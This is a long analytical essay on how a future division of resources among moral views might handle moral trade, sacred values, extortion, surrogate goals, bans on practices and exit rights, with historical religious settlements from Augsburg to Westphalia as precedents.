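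In another case, people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on common goods, even when cooperation makes those goods much cheaper for each person. Forethought thinks people behave this way today, since those who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others rarely move money from personal spending to charity. A view that set aside 2% of its galaxies for other people's moral causes would still set aside 2% under a perfect contract.

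People may also prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. If a nationalist values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as one to the world, an agreement with 1 billion compatriots is worth ten times as much to them as an agreement with 10 billion people worldwide. Followers of a religion with a billion members might likewise pool their galaxies to build temples, even if they would also like animals in other people's shares to stop suffering.

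### Offers that make things worse

Even if the terms are right and nobody can free-ride, people may refuse to trade. Ord notes that someone who believes in strict moral rules won't accept a deal that requires breaking one. An opponent of suffering might think it wrong to give a galaxy to anyone who keeps animals in pain, and would then refuse the deal at v = 0.4, which leaves 8.3 galaxies wild.

Some offers can even increase hostility. In *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges and colleagues (2007) ran experiments with Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students, some of whom supported Hamas. *Sacred Barriers to Conflict Resolution*, by Atran, Axelrod and Davis, describes the proposals that participants considered, which dealt with whether to give up territory in return for peace, who should govern Jerusalem, whether Palestinian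 refugees could return to the homes they had left in Israel, and whether to accept the other side's sacred values as valid. The researchers measured participants' outrage and inclination towards violence.

In experiments, when a proposed deal asked people to compromise on something they held sacred, adding a material incentive increased violent opposition to it. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values. Coase's theory cannot explain the first result, because it assumes that an extra payment can only make a deal more attractive. The experiments recorded reactions to proposed deals, and people might respond differently to a real agreement that their own leaders supported.

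A later paper, *What Sustains Wars*, draws a similar lesson from behavioural and brain studies of people willing to fight. It warns that trying to buy off devoted adversaries could well backfire, though it accepts that calculation also plays a large part in struggles for power and resources.

These findings matter most for disputes like the one over the Temple Mount. Offering either side a thousand galaxies to give up its claim might insult believers, even if an economist might find the offer generous. The nature-lover might also be insulted if wild nature is sacred to it, and then the galaxies in the table would be the wrong thing to offer whatever the value of v.

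Ord suggests softening the problem with a currency that people could exchange only for moral services, so that nobody has to trade something sacred for ordinary wealth. Victoria and Paul's arrangement is already somewhat like this, because each gives way on a matter that the other cares about morally. A traditionalist might likewise be more willing to tolerate copied minds if the hedonist gave up one of its own cherished practices than if it offered more territory.

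## Does caring about other shares invite extortion?

The nature-lover wants compensation for giving up something it loves, but other parties could demand compensation from the suffering-minimiser for not creating suffering that they never wanted. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't mind the mistreatment of animals, but Bob does. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. If he agrees, he loses the resources, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

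The hedonist in the hundred-galaxy example could do the same. It has no use for wild nature, so filling one of its galaxies with it would lower its own score from 25 to 24 and the suffering-minimiser's from −25 to −26. Suppose it threatens to do this unless the suffering-minimiser gives it 22 galaxies. The suffering-minimiser can agree without losing anything it values. The three galaxies it has left are just enough for a deal with the nature-lover, who would make all its galaxies suffering-free in exchange for 2.8 extra ones if it valued suffering-free nature at 0.9. But the traditionalist could then make the same threat and demand the last three. If the suffering-minimiser gives them up, it has too few galaxies left for the deal with the nature-lover, and 25 galaxies of suffering remain.

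The hedonist might be bluffing, because once the suffering-minimiser has refused, the hedonist would lose a galaxy and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. An unbreakable contract would remove that doubt, so the technology that could make honest trades reliable would also make threats more believable.

### Threats, ordinary use and fair prices

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement that a party will do something harmful, which it would otherwise have no interest in doing, unless it gets what it wants. By this definition, the nature-lover threatens nobody when it fills its galaxies with wild nature, because it would do so even if nobody minded. Asking for 2.8 galaxies in return for stopping is not a threat either, since that would just compensate it for what it would lose. Asking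 for all 25 is a tough bargain, but the nature-lover would still be giving up something it wants. The hedonist's demand is a threat because the hedonist would never create wild nature if the suffering-minimiser didn't hate it.

Some cases are only partly threats. If the nature-lover adds more parasites than it would otherwise want, to get more in a bargain, only the extra parasites are a threat.

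The definition also depends on the baseline. Suppose the hedonist has one unsettled galaxy, which it plans to fill with copied minds in a hundred years. The traditionalist values the copied minds at −0.4. The hedonist offers to use other blissful minds instead, which it values at 0.9, if the traditionalist gives it 0.3 of a galaxy. Relative to the empty galaxy, the traditionalist ends up at −0.3 if it accepts and −0.4 if it refuses.

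| Baseline | Traditionalist's score there | Change if it pays | The offer looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hedonist would do if nobody could pay it | −0.4 | +0.1 | a trade |
| The present, with the galaxy still empty | 0 | −0.3 | a threat |
| A world in which the hedonist never existed | 0 | −0.3 | a threat |
| What the settlement allows, if it permits copying | −0.4 | +0.1 | a trade |
| What the settlement allows, if it forbids copying | 0 | −0.3 | a threat |

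If the present is the baseline, almost any new project that somebody dislikes becomes a threat as soon as its owner offers to drop it in return for something. If the baseline is a world without the hedonist, having neighbours with different tastes starts to look like extortion. A baseline of legal rights gives clear answers, but only after the holders of the views have settled what the rights should be.

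The most natural baseline is what the hedonist would otherwise do, but only the hedonist may know what that is. The baseline might also change. If people can redesign their own minds, the hedonist could make itself enjoy wild nature a little, and its threat to the suffering-minimiser would become something it planned to do anyway. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann writes that it is "quite difficult" to tell threats from trades that benefit both sides.

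### Who loses most

A successful threat transfers resources, but a failed one may be carried out, leaving a galaxy full of something terrible. Suppose a view's value is the number of good galaxies minus *k* times the number of bad ones, and a threat is carried out in one galaxy out of 100 while the other 99 are good. The total is 98 when *k* is 1, and −1 when *k* is 100. When *k* is 1, 50 of the 100 galaxies would have to be bad to cancel out the good ones. Views that add up goods and bads separately, with a ceiling on goods and no floor under bads, are vulnerable in the same way.

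The bads in a threat are also likely to be worse than the bads that come from other people's tastes. The nature-lover's galaxies contain suffering as a by-product, but a threatener would look for the things that the target hates most and that take the fewest resources to make.

Even threats that nobody carries out can do damage. Forethought points out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

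Cooperation between objectors may make extortion worse. In the earlier example, 100 views each own one galaxy and lose 0.05 for every galaxy of wild nature elsewhere. Each view would give up at most 0.05 of a galaxy to prevent one such galaxy, which is too little to make a threat worthwhile, but together they would give up as much as 5. A fund that lets them buy out a nature-lover therefore also gives an extortionist a reason to threaten them.

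Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, writing for Forethought, don't expect extortion to leave groups whose members care about each other's shares worse off overall, because cooperation also lets the members fund things they all want. They are more worried about *downside-focused* agents, who care mainly about preventing bad outcomes. If the group uses its fund to create flourishing civilisations, a suffering-minimiser in the group gains nothing, but would still bear the full loss if somebody carried out a threat against the group.

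### Being paid to take offence

People have a reason to hide what they hate if others might use it to threaten them, but they have a reason to exaggerate it if they will be compensated. Suppose a settlement requires the hedonist to compensate the traditionalist with galaxies for its dislike of copied minds. The traditionalist's true loss is 0.4 of a galaxy for each galaxy of copies. If it reports this, the hedonist keeps 17.9 of its 25 galaxies and hands over 7.1, and the traditionalist's score is 25, the same as it would have been without any copies. If it claims to lose 0.8 per galaxy, the hedonist keeps 13.9 and hands over 11.1, and the traditionalist's true score rises to 30.6, so it is better off than if there were no copies.

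The traditionalist needn't lie, because it could teach its children to find copied minds unbearable, and their distress would be real. Baumann thinks a whole society might be able to instil a fairly arbitrary goal in its next generation. He suggests that people's fury at the burning of flags or holy books could be seen similarly, as a stand-in for concern about the success of a country or religion, though he calls this reading debatable and doubts that anyone planned such reactions.

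Cultivating outrage also exposes a view to more threats, because anyone can threaten to provoke that outrage. The view gains only if the compensation outweighs this added exposure.

Behaviour is the usual evidence of sincerity. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that somebody who often takes steps to avoid death gives strong evidence of caring about survival. Observers can learn little about a view's additive concerns for other shares from how it runs its own. They learn more if the view gave up resources to stop a practice elsewhere before anyone offered compensation.

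A settlement could also test a claim by offering a choice. If the traditionalist says it loses the equivalent of 0.8 galaxies for each galaxy of copies, the hedonist could offer either to stop copying in one galaxy or to keep copying there and give the traditionalist 0.6 of a galaxy. The traditionalist would prefer the first option if its loss is really 0.8, but the second if its loss is only 0.4. The hedonist must be willing to carry out either option, because a traditionalist that expects a bluff will refuse the compensation to make its claim look true.

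This test can't detect a cultivated objection, because the distress is sincere by the time anyone measures it. Detecting one would require knowing when and why the objection began. The settlement could count only objections held before negotiations started, if there were a way to check the history of people's values. But people would then rush to acquire objections before the deadline, and the rule would exclude objections to practices nobody had yet imagined, such as factory farming in 1900.

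### Banning threats and refusing to pay

The most direct defence is a law against threats. Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if doing so has some downsides. But it doubts that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. Parties who expect to profit from threats have little reason to accept one. A court would also have to choose a baseline, and the traditionalist and the hedonist would each argue for the row of the table that favours them.

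The suffering-minimiser could instead announce that it never gives in to threats. This works only if others are almost certain that it means it. Suppose the hedonist thinks the suffering-minimiser will give in with probability *p*, and would carry out its threat if refused. On average, the hedonist then gains 22*p* and loses 1 − *p* by making the threat, so the threat is worth making if *p* is above 1/23, or about 4%. The announcement is also hard to believe when the suffering-minimiser would lose nothing it values by giving in.

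A blanket refusal would block honest trades too, including the one that ends all the suffering in exchange for 2.8 galaxies. It could also provoke retaliation, because threateners lose out when a target commits never to give in and so have a reason to punish such commitments. Baumann points out that the punishment would fall on what the target really cares about. He doesn't consider this decisive, and thinks firm refusal may still be valuable.

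Both sides can also make incompatible commitments. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is about preventing conflict between AI systems that can bind themselves. In its example, two systems each lock in a demand for 60% of a contested resource before either can see the other's demand. Neither can back down, although both would have preferred a compromise.

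### Decoy goals

A *surrogate goal* is something unimportant that a potential target deliberately starts to care about, in the hope that threats will be aimed at it instead of at what matters. Threats will still happen, but the aim is to make them harmless. In Baumann's example, Alice is afraid that someone will threaten to kill her, so she makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now demand money by threatening to make one. She may still pay, but if she refuses, the worst outcome is that the extortionist makes the sphere.

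The decoy has to meet several conditions:

- It must not distract Alice from her other goals, which is why it is something that almost never occurs naturally.
- Threateners must believe that she cares about it.
- It should be about as easy to threaten as her life. If it is harder, extortionists will go on threatening her life, and if it is easier, she will attract more threats.

These conditions conflict. If people judge what Alice values by what she does, they will believe she cares about spheres only if she spends resources on preventing them, which is the distraction she wanted to avoid. She also can't know exactly how many resources the other side would need for each threat, so she may have to make the decoy more attractive to be safe. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that this worsens her bargaining position.

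Decoys are even harder to use when many parties care about the same thing, as they would in a division. If ten parties all hate animal suffering and each adopts a different decoy, an extortionist may prefer to threaten the animals, because that puts pressure on all ten at once. Baumann suggests that the decoys would have to overlap in the same way as the original concerns, which he calls a difficult coordination problem.

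Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea on language-model agents, in what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. In each of 101 scenarios, somebody threatened either to spend money on harming the person the agent worked for or to burn an equal amount, and they checked whether the agent gave in equally often to both kinds of threat. Telling the agent to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked best, closely followed by a three-step method in which the model spots a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version without access to the original.

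The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the agents' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% after training. The experiment used old models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It didn't test whether extortionists would switch to the decoy, and its scenarios left out third parties whom a threat might affect.

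### Making failed bargains less costly

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, no matter what they would otherwise have done. So the parties don't need to agree on who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example with two players who can each dare or swerve. The second player can also concede everything, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this, because swerving always gives them more. But 8 is more than the two can get in total any other way, so they make a binding agreement. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the agreement determines what they then do and who pays whom.

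| What they write | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first player dares and the second swerves, the second actually concedes and the first gives back 3 of the 8. Every new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so the incentive to dare has the same structure as before. The players should therefore write down whatever they would have done anyway, and neither can end up worse off.

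*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another version, in which the parties bargain as usual but, if the bargaining fails, switch to an outcome better for both. For example, two sides heading for mutual destruction might still fight, but without their worst weapons.

All this requires binding commitments, and there may be many possible improvements to choose from. Sauerberg and Oesterheld simulated 50,000 random games of each of several sizes. Allowing payments between players made improvements more common and larger, but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one.

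Making failed negotiations less harmful could also encourage recklessness, because parties who expect little harm may demand more from the start. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects others to join only if taking part doesn't have this effect. It also thinks surrogate goals, which direct threats at a harmless decoy, may work only if parties adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. A party that fixes its demands first, knowing that the decoy will absorb any threats, has little reason to keep those demands modest.

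### Why so little is public

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann wrote the first public post about them in 2017. Much of the later work comes from the same small group. Forethought explains that learning about threats can make people more likely to use them, so researchers hesitate to publish what they find. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into the subject closely, despite its importance. They also don't estimate what fraction of resources people would spend on carrying out threats.

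## Could a short list of banned practices hold a division together?

Trade can't end the suffering in the nature-lover's galaxies if the nature-lover sees no value in nature without suffering, and paying people to stop a practice encourages others to threaten it. A *common floor* (a short list of practices, such as torture, banned in every share) might do better. Each view would otherwise run its own share. The floor would also help against extortion. If the hedonist threatened to torture animals unless somebody paid, it would be threatening to break the settlement, and whoever enforced the floor would have a reason to step in.

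### What a ban costs

In the hundred-galaxy example, a ban on torture lowers no view's score, because none of the four views wants torture. When a view does want the banned thing, its loss depends on how much it values the best legal substitute. Suppose a settlement bans copied minds, which raises the traditionalist's score from 15 to 25. If the hedonist values other blissful minds at 0.9, its score falls from 25 to 22.5. If the best substitute is worth only 0.1 to the hedonist, its score falls to 2.5. The traditionalist gains 10 in both cases, so the objectors' gain from a ban can't be used to estimate the practitioners' loss.

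Bans usually sacrifice little when the harm is a side effect, as with cages for hens. But they can eliminate most of the value of a share under a linear view, where that value depends heavily on exactly how each galaxy is used. Forethought suggests that a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left. Many people would find such lives degrading and could ban them everywhere without giving up anything they wanted. But if a hedonist's next-best use of a galaxy were worth a thousandth as much, the hedonist would lose 99.9% of the galaxy's value.

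Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that, under majority rule, people could ban things that they don't especially value but that a minority values highly. In a note to Forethought's *Better Futures*, they compare this to drug laws. Most rich countries make it a crime to distribute MDMA and psychedelics, which most people don't value highly but a minority does, and which are arguably not very harmful to society. The analogy understates the problem in one way, because people who dislike their country's drug laws can look for a country with laxer ones, whereas a common floor applies in every share.

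### Three designs

Three well-known proposals let communities live by different rules under a central authority with limited powers. They differ in what that authority may forbid.

Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asks whether one kind of life could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, the baseball player Yogi Berra and many others. He finds that unbelievable, and thinks nobody could design the best society just by thinking about it anyway. In his meta-utopia, people try out communities and leave the ones they don't like, so bad designs lose their members. The central authority is a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2023) points out that communities inside the framework needn't be libertarian themselves. A community could abolish private property or impose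 a strict religious code on members who agreed to it.

Nozick distinguishes three types of utopian, whom Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) describes as follows:

- *Imperialistic* utopians think it right to force everyone into their own kind of community.
- *Missionary* utopians also want everyone to live in one kind of community, but rely on persuasion.
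- *Existential* utopians only want their kind of community to exist and be viable, so that people who want it can live in it.

Existential utopians can get what they want from their own share. Missionary utopians also care about what happens outside theirs, but they accept limits on how they pursue that concern, so they can support the framework too. Imperialistic utopians can't support it, and they won't go away, since, as Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* notes, they vote and post on social media like everyone else.

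The suffering-minimiser doesn't quite fit any of these types. They would be content with any kind of community, or with empty space, as long as nobody suffered. But like an imperialistic utopian, they want to set a limit that others haven't accepted.

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, imagines a wizard who reveals an uninhabited group of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, social justice activists another, and people who want to lose weight a third, where nobody may leave open boxes of donuts around. A united government, UniGov, forbids communities to wage war, to harm one another through pollution, or to broadcast material into communities that don't want it. It also punishes any community that stops people from leaving, and enforces strict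 laws on child-rearing. It doesn't act on mere disapproval, so if one island bans all films that lack strong minority characters and another bans all but wholesome ones, neither has grounds to complain about the other.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives the centre the least power. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a society of many authorities that tolerate one another, none of them entitled to impose its idea of justice on the rest. The state is one of these authorities, and its main job is to keep the peace. The society is liberal because people are free to join and leave associations. In *Cultural Toleration* (1997), Kukathas accepts that under such toleration communities might raise children illiterate, arrange marriages, withhold conventional medical care and inflict cruel punishments.

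| Design | What the centre may forbid | What it does about children |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Force, theft, fraud, breach of contract | Somehow ensures that they learn about other ways of life |
| Alexander | War, pollution, unwanted broadcasts, blocking exit, abusive child-rearing | Sends a teacher to every community |
| Kukathas | Breaches of the peace, holding members captive | Leaves them to the community |

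None of these designs would help the animals in the nature-lover's galaxies, and all three would let consenting adults perform a painful initiation rite. A ban on all severe suffering, whoever undergoes it and whether or not they consented, would go well beyond them. Nozick himself didn't move toward such a ban. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he wrote in 2001 that a society should use coercion only to enforce an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights (rights against interference).

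### The right to leave

All three designs rely on people's freedom to leave. The argument is that a community will lose members it treats badly. Alexander imagines factory owners who let their workers unionise because the workers would otherwise move to the communally owned factory down the road.

People usually lose something by leaving a community. In the thought experiment behind Nozick's framework, people who dislike their world can imagine a better one and move there. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that moving between real communities can be burdensome, so people may stay in one they dislike. Staying is evidence of contentment only if leaving is easy and nobody is forcing them to stay. Suppose moving would reduce someone's welfare by 40 points. Their community could then treat them up to 40 points worse than the best alternative would before they had a reason to go.

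Alexander himself doesn't regard his archipelago as a practical solution. He points out that Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws by renting a room in another one, but few move for political reasons because their property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. He would still like the world to become somewhat more like the archipelago.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made the best-known criticism in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002). She argued that the people who most need to leave a community are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger, and grow up learning that their place is in the home. By the time a woman might want to leave, she may have children, no money of her own and little idea of how to live elsewhere. She may also love her religion and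 her family and want only the unfair rules to change. Because everyone knows she is unlikely to leave, she has less influence over those rules.

Kukathas's position allows for this, since he thinks people can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. That is a coherent account of freedom, but it makes exit a weak safeguard against cruelty. Okin's criticism suggests that the centre would have to do more than let people leave, for example by guaranteeing girls an education and giving people who leave some money.

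Nozick saw the difficulty in the case of children. He wrote that there must be some way to ensure they learn about the range of alternatives, but left the details open. Alexander would make every child take a class from a UniGov representative, who describes the other communities and explains how to ask for a ticket out. In *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children*, Natural Rights Libertarian fears that a central standard would suit some communities badly and let the state decide what to teach on contested questions, and proposes instead that people who received too little education could sue their parents or their community's leaders once they grew up. But the worst-educated are the least likely to know that courts exist and that their schooling was poor, and they would need to know both to sue. Natural Rights Libertarian suggests that a relative might sue on a child's behalf.

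### Beings made to stay

Beings that a view creates inside its share are a harder problem, because their creators may choose what those beings want. Forethought imagines uncomplaining digital minds that might willingly perform, or even enjoy, a kind of servitude that is still bad. Even if UniGov's teacher told such a mind about every other community, it would choose to stay.

In Nozick's thought experiment, as Bader explains, people who imagine new worlds may not specify the inhabitants' preferences, directly or indirectly. Without that rule, anyone could stipulate that everybody in their world thinks it the best possible, and the test of whether people want to stay would be trivial. If a moral view's supporters can design minds, they could do what the rule forbids.

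Even a digital mind that wanted to leave would face unusual obstacles. It would need a computer elsewhere to run on, and its creators could control its messages or pause it. They could also keep a copy, so even if one mind escaped, another just like it would remain.

A common floor is therefore most useful where the option to leave doesn't protect the minds involved. It could ban creating minds whose lives contain more suffering than happiness, and the hedonist would lose nothing. Or it could ban minds that are incapable of wanting to leave. That would cover servants designed to be content, but it might also cover the hedonist's blissful minds, which have no reason to leave. Either rule would need somebody to check what happens inside each share. Wild animals can't leave either, so a floor based on this reasoning would have to address the nature-lover's galaxies, where a ban would require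 the largest sacrifice.

### Refusing to buy

Instead of tolerating a practice everywhere or banning it everywhere, a view can keep the practice's products out of its own share. Two legal disputes show how this works and where it fails.

In 2009, the European Union banned the sale of seal products because many Europeans objected to how hunters kill seals, but it exempted products of traditional Inuit hunts. The ban didn't forbid anyone in Canada or Norway to hunt, but both countries lost customers and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members promise not to discriminate against one another's goods, but they may restrict trade when necessary to protect public morals.

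In 2014, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. Canada and Norway had suggested admitting certified and labelled products from humane hunts, but the Appellate Body agreed with the EU that this alternative was not reasonably available. But it ruled against the way the EU had applied the ban. The Inuit exception in practice favoured hunters in Greenland over those in Canada, and the EU hadn't shown how its concern for seals' welfare was consistent with exempting hunts that could cause them the same pain. The EU tightened its exceptions in 2015 and kept the ban.

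The other dispute was about California's Proposition 12. Besides its rules on eggs, the measure forbids the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. California buys almost all its pork from other states, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns lived elsewhere and couldn't vote on the measure. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, they argued that the measure violated the US Constitution, which gives Congress power over trade between the states and which courts have long read as limiting states' interference with that trade.

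In May 2023, the Supreme Court ruled for California by five votes to four. It held that a state law which doesn't favour local producers isn't invalid just because it changes how people do business elsewhere. The dissenters agreed, but would have let the farmers try to prove that the burden on trade outweighed the benefits. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the dissenters, warned that other states might likewise refuse fruit picked by illegal immigrants, or goods made by workers paid less than $20 an hour.

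Refusing to buy has an advantage over a common floor, because those who value the practice can continue it if they accept a smaller market. Hunters can still kill seals, and farmers can still keep sows in small pens and sell the pork in states that allow it. But the objectors' influence depends entirely on trade. If the nature-lover sells nothing from its galaxies, the suffering-minimiser has nothing to boycott. Market pressure therefore works best against practices done for money, which a floor could also ban with little loss.

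### Who writes the list

How much a floor harms minorities depends heavily on the procedure for adding practices to it. Suppose three of the four views in the example must agree to a ban. The hedonist and the traditionalist don't care about wild nature, so the suffering-minimiser could give each of them a galaxy in return for voting to ban nature that includes suffering. The suffering-minimiser has no other use for the galaxies. If the nature-lover valued only nature that includes suffering, its score would fall from 25 to 0 unless it outbid the suffering-minimiser for one of the votes. An ordinary trade could not have produced this outcome, because the nature-lover would have had to agree to it. Voters may also have motives unrelated to the ban. Forethought notes that democratic procedures can reward people for voting to signal loyalty to their group.

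If every view had to agree, the nature-lover would be safe, and the floor would contain only bans that left nobody much worse off or whose losers accepted compensation. But unanimity would also let a view that valued cruelty veto bans. MacAskill and Assadi expect such people to be rare, but a rule that a single sadist can block would be a poor way to ban torture. Requiring agreement from nine views in ten would stop a lone sadist from blocking a ban, but it would also leave other small minorities without a veto.

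Timing may matter as much as the voting rule. Forethought suggests that people might be more willing to accept a widely endorsed procedure now than later, because they don't yet know what they would want after long reflection. By the same reasoning, people who write the list of bans early might keep it short, because any ban could turn out to forbid something they will come to value.

Once a floor exists, there is pressure to add to it. Each new ban can seem minor by itself. If every ban takes 2% of whatever value a view has left, five bans leave it with 90%, but the sixth takes it below the threshold for a near-best future, and after 35 it has less than half its original value. Alexander explains why arguments about harm tend to lengthen such lists. A *strict* principle of harm lets governments act only against violence and theft, while a *loose* one also covers indirect harms, such as tobacco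 advertising or media that weaken the moral fabric of society. He thinks almost nobody wants to keep to the strict principle, but under the loose one people can argue for banning gay marriage because it might spread disease, or religious schools because their pupils might grow up to commit hate crimes. These arguments never end, and the more powerful group usually wins.

A settlement could limit this growth by restricting the reasons for a ban, for instance to severe suffering of beings who can't consent or leave. This would give judges a good deal of power, because they would have to decide whether a proposed ban met the test, as WTO judges did when they asked whether the Inuit exception matched the reason for the seal ban.

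Fixing the list permanently would remove the temptation to extend it, but people could then not respond to new practices, such as whatever they might later do to digital minds. One compromise would be to let a large majority ban a new practice for a limited period, with the ban lapsing unless an equally large majority renewed it. Practitioners would then have time to develop substitutes and to show how much they had lost. But the time limit would do little for people who think the best use of their galaxies is the practice that the majority keeps voting to ban.

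## What do religious toleration settlements show?

Europeans have previously divided territory among groups that condemned each other. In the sixteenth century the Reformation split the western Church, and many Catholics and Protestants came to believe that the other side's worship offended God and led souls to hell. When neither side could eliminate the other, rulers made settlements that allowed both to continue. Four of these settlements resemble a division of the future.

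| Settlement | Who had the choice | Believers in the wrong place | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augsburg, 1555 | Each ruler, between two faiths | Could sell up and emigrate | War from 1618 |
| Warsaw, 1573 | Each noble | Depended on their lord | Parliament whittled it away from 1658 |
| Nantes, 1598 | Each person, but Protestants could worship only in certain places | Had to travel to worship | The king revoked it in 1685 |
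| Westphalia, 1648 | Largely fixed by how things stood in 1624 | Could worship at home, or emigrate | Lasted until 1803 |

### Augsburg and the ruler's choice

The Holy Roman Empire was a union of several hundred principalities and cities in central Europe under an elected emperor. After two wars connected with religion, its princes met at Augsburg in 1555 and agreed on a peace. *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, from German History in Documents and Images, translates the main articles. Catholic and Lutheran rulers promised not to attack each other over religion, and each could require his subjects to accept his faith or leave. The peace excluded every other faith, including Calvinism. Lawyers later summed this up as *cuius regio, eius religio*, "whose realm, his religion".

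One article barred rulers from trying to convert another ruler's subjects or taking them under their protection. A Lutheran prince who heard that a Catholic neighbour was mistreating Lutherans therefore had no right to step in. Those Lutherans could sell their property and emigrate with their families once they had paid any overdue taxes. Lords kept their customary right to charge a fee for release from servile obligations, so a serf also had to buy his freedom before he could emigrate. *Augsburg 1555*, from the European teaching project RETOPEA, stresses that only the princes and cities had freedom of religion.

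The peace held for 63 years. *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555*, a scholarly chapter on the treaty, traces many later conflicts to its omissions and ambiguities. One of the worst ambiguities concerned Church property. Protestant rulers had taken over many monasteries, and the treaty let them keep what they had held in 1552. *Fuchs, Ralf-Peter, Ein „Medium zum Frieden“* (Duhamelle 2010), a review of a book by the historian Ralf-Peter Fuchs, explains that Catholics thought this date ended such takeovers, while Protestants thought it justified later ones. In 1629, in the middle of the Thirty Years' War, the emperor imposed the Catholic reading by decree. The king of Sweden then invaded, partly to get the decree cancelled.

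### Warsaw and Nantes

Poland-Lithuania reached its settlement without a religious war. Its king died in 1572 without an heir, and in January 1573, before electing a new one, the nobles promised to keep the peace among themselves despite their differences in faith. They drew no borders between religions and proclaimed no general freedom of conscience. Their agreement confirmed lords' power over disobedient subjects, and historians disagree about whether this let a lord dictate his peasants' religion.

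From 1576, kings swore at their coronations to uphold the Warsaw Confederation. Polish Protestants did better under it than Protestants in any other country where they weren't in power. A Dutch Protestant petition cited it in 1578. Rome was hostile to it, and Gregorowicz's *IMPIETAS GRAVISSIMA* (Latin for "most serious impiety") describes such concessions to dissenters as one of the most significant issues for papal policy in the region.

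The promise depended on the strength of the Protestant nobility, and over the next century many noble families returned to Catholicism. In 1658 parliament ordered the Polish Brethren, who rejected the doctrine of the Trinity, to convert or leave. In 1668 it forbade Catholics to change their religion, and in the 1730s it barred non-Catholics from parliament and most offices. Historians still disagree about what the nobles had achieved. Schramm (1975), in *Ein Meilenstein der Glaubensfreiheit*, calls the act a milestone of religious freedom, while Ptaszyński (2024) calls it "intolerant" in the title of *NIETOLERANCYJNA KONFEDERACJA WARSZAWSKA*.

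In France, King Henry IV, a former Protestant who had become a Catholic, ended decades of civil war with the Edict of Nantes in 1598. According to Macmillan's *Legislating Tolerance*, the edict had 92 general articles, 56 secret ones and two royal warrants, and drew largely on earlier edicts. Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)* lists terms favouring each side. Protestants gained freedom of opinion, access to public office and the right to hold synods, but they had to pay tithes to Catholic priests and return buildings that had once been Catholic. They could hold services only in certain places, which, according to World History Encyclopedia, did not include Paris and its surroundings.

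Henry's official aim was still to reunite France in one faith, as History of War's *Edict of Nantes, 13 April 1598* points out. One of the warrants let Protestants keep garrisons in fortified towns, which gave them some means of enforcing the rest of the settlement. After more fighting in the 1620s, Louis XIII took the towns away, leaving Protestants dependent on the king's goodwill. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict, claiming that most Protestants had converted and no longer needed it. He had their churches demolished, banished pastors who wouldn't convert, and forbade other Protestants to leave. Roughly 200,000 people fled anyway, and others kept their faith in secret.

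### Westphalia and the year 1624

The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, confirmed the Augsburg terms and extended them to Calvinists. Its main innovation was a reference date. With some exceptions, Church property and rights of worship were to return to the state they were in on 1 January 1624 and stay that way. If a ruler changed his religion, he could no longer make his subjects follow him.

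The rule worked partly because it was arbitrary. Each side had proposed the dates that suited it best, and Duhamelle reports that nobody knows exactly why the negotiators settled on 1624. They may have chosen it because neither side had suggested it at first, so nobody knew in detail what they would gain or lose. The negotiators also gave the rule no expiry date, which avoided a repeat of the argument over 1552.

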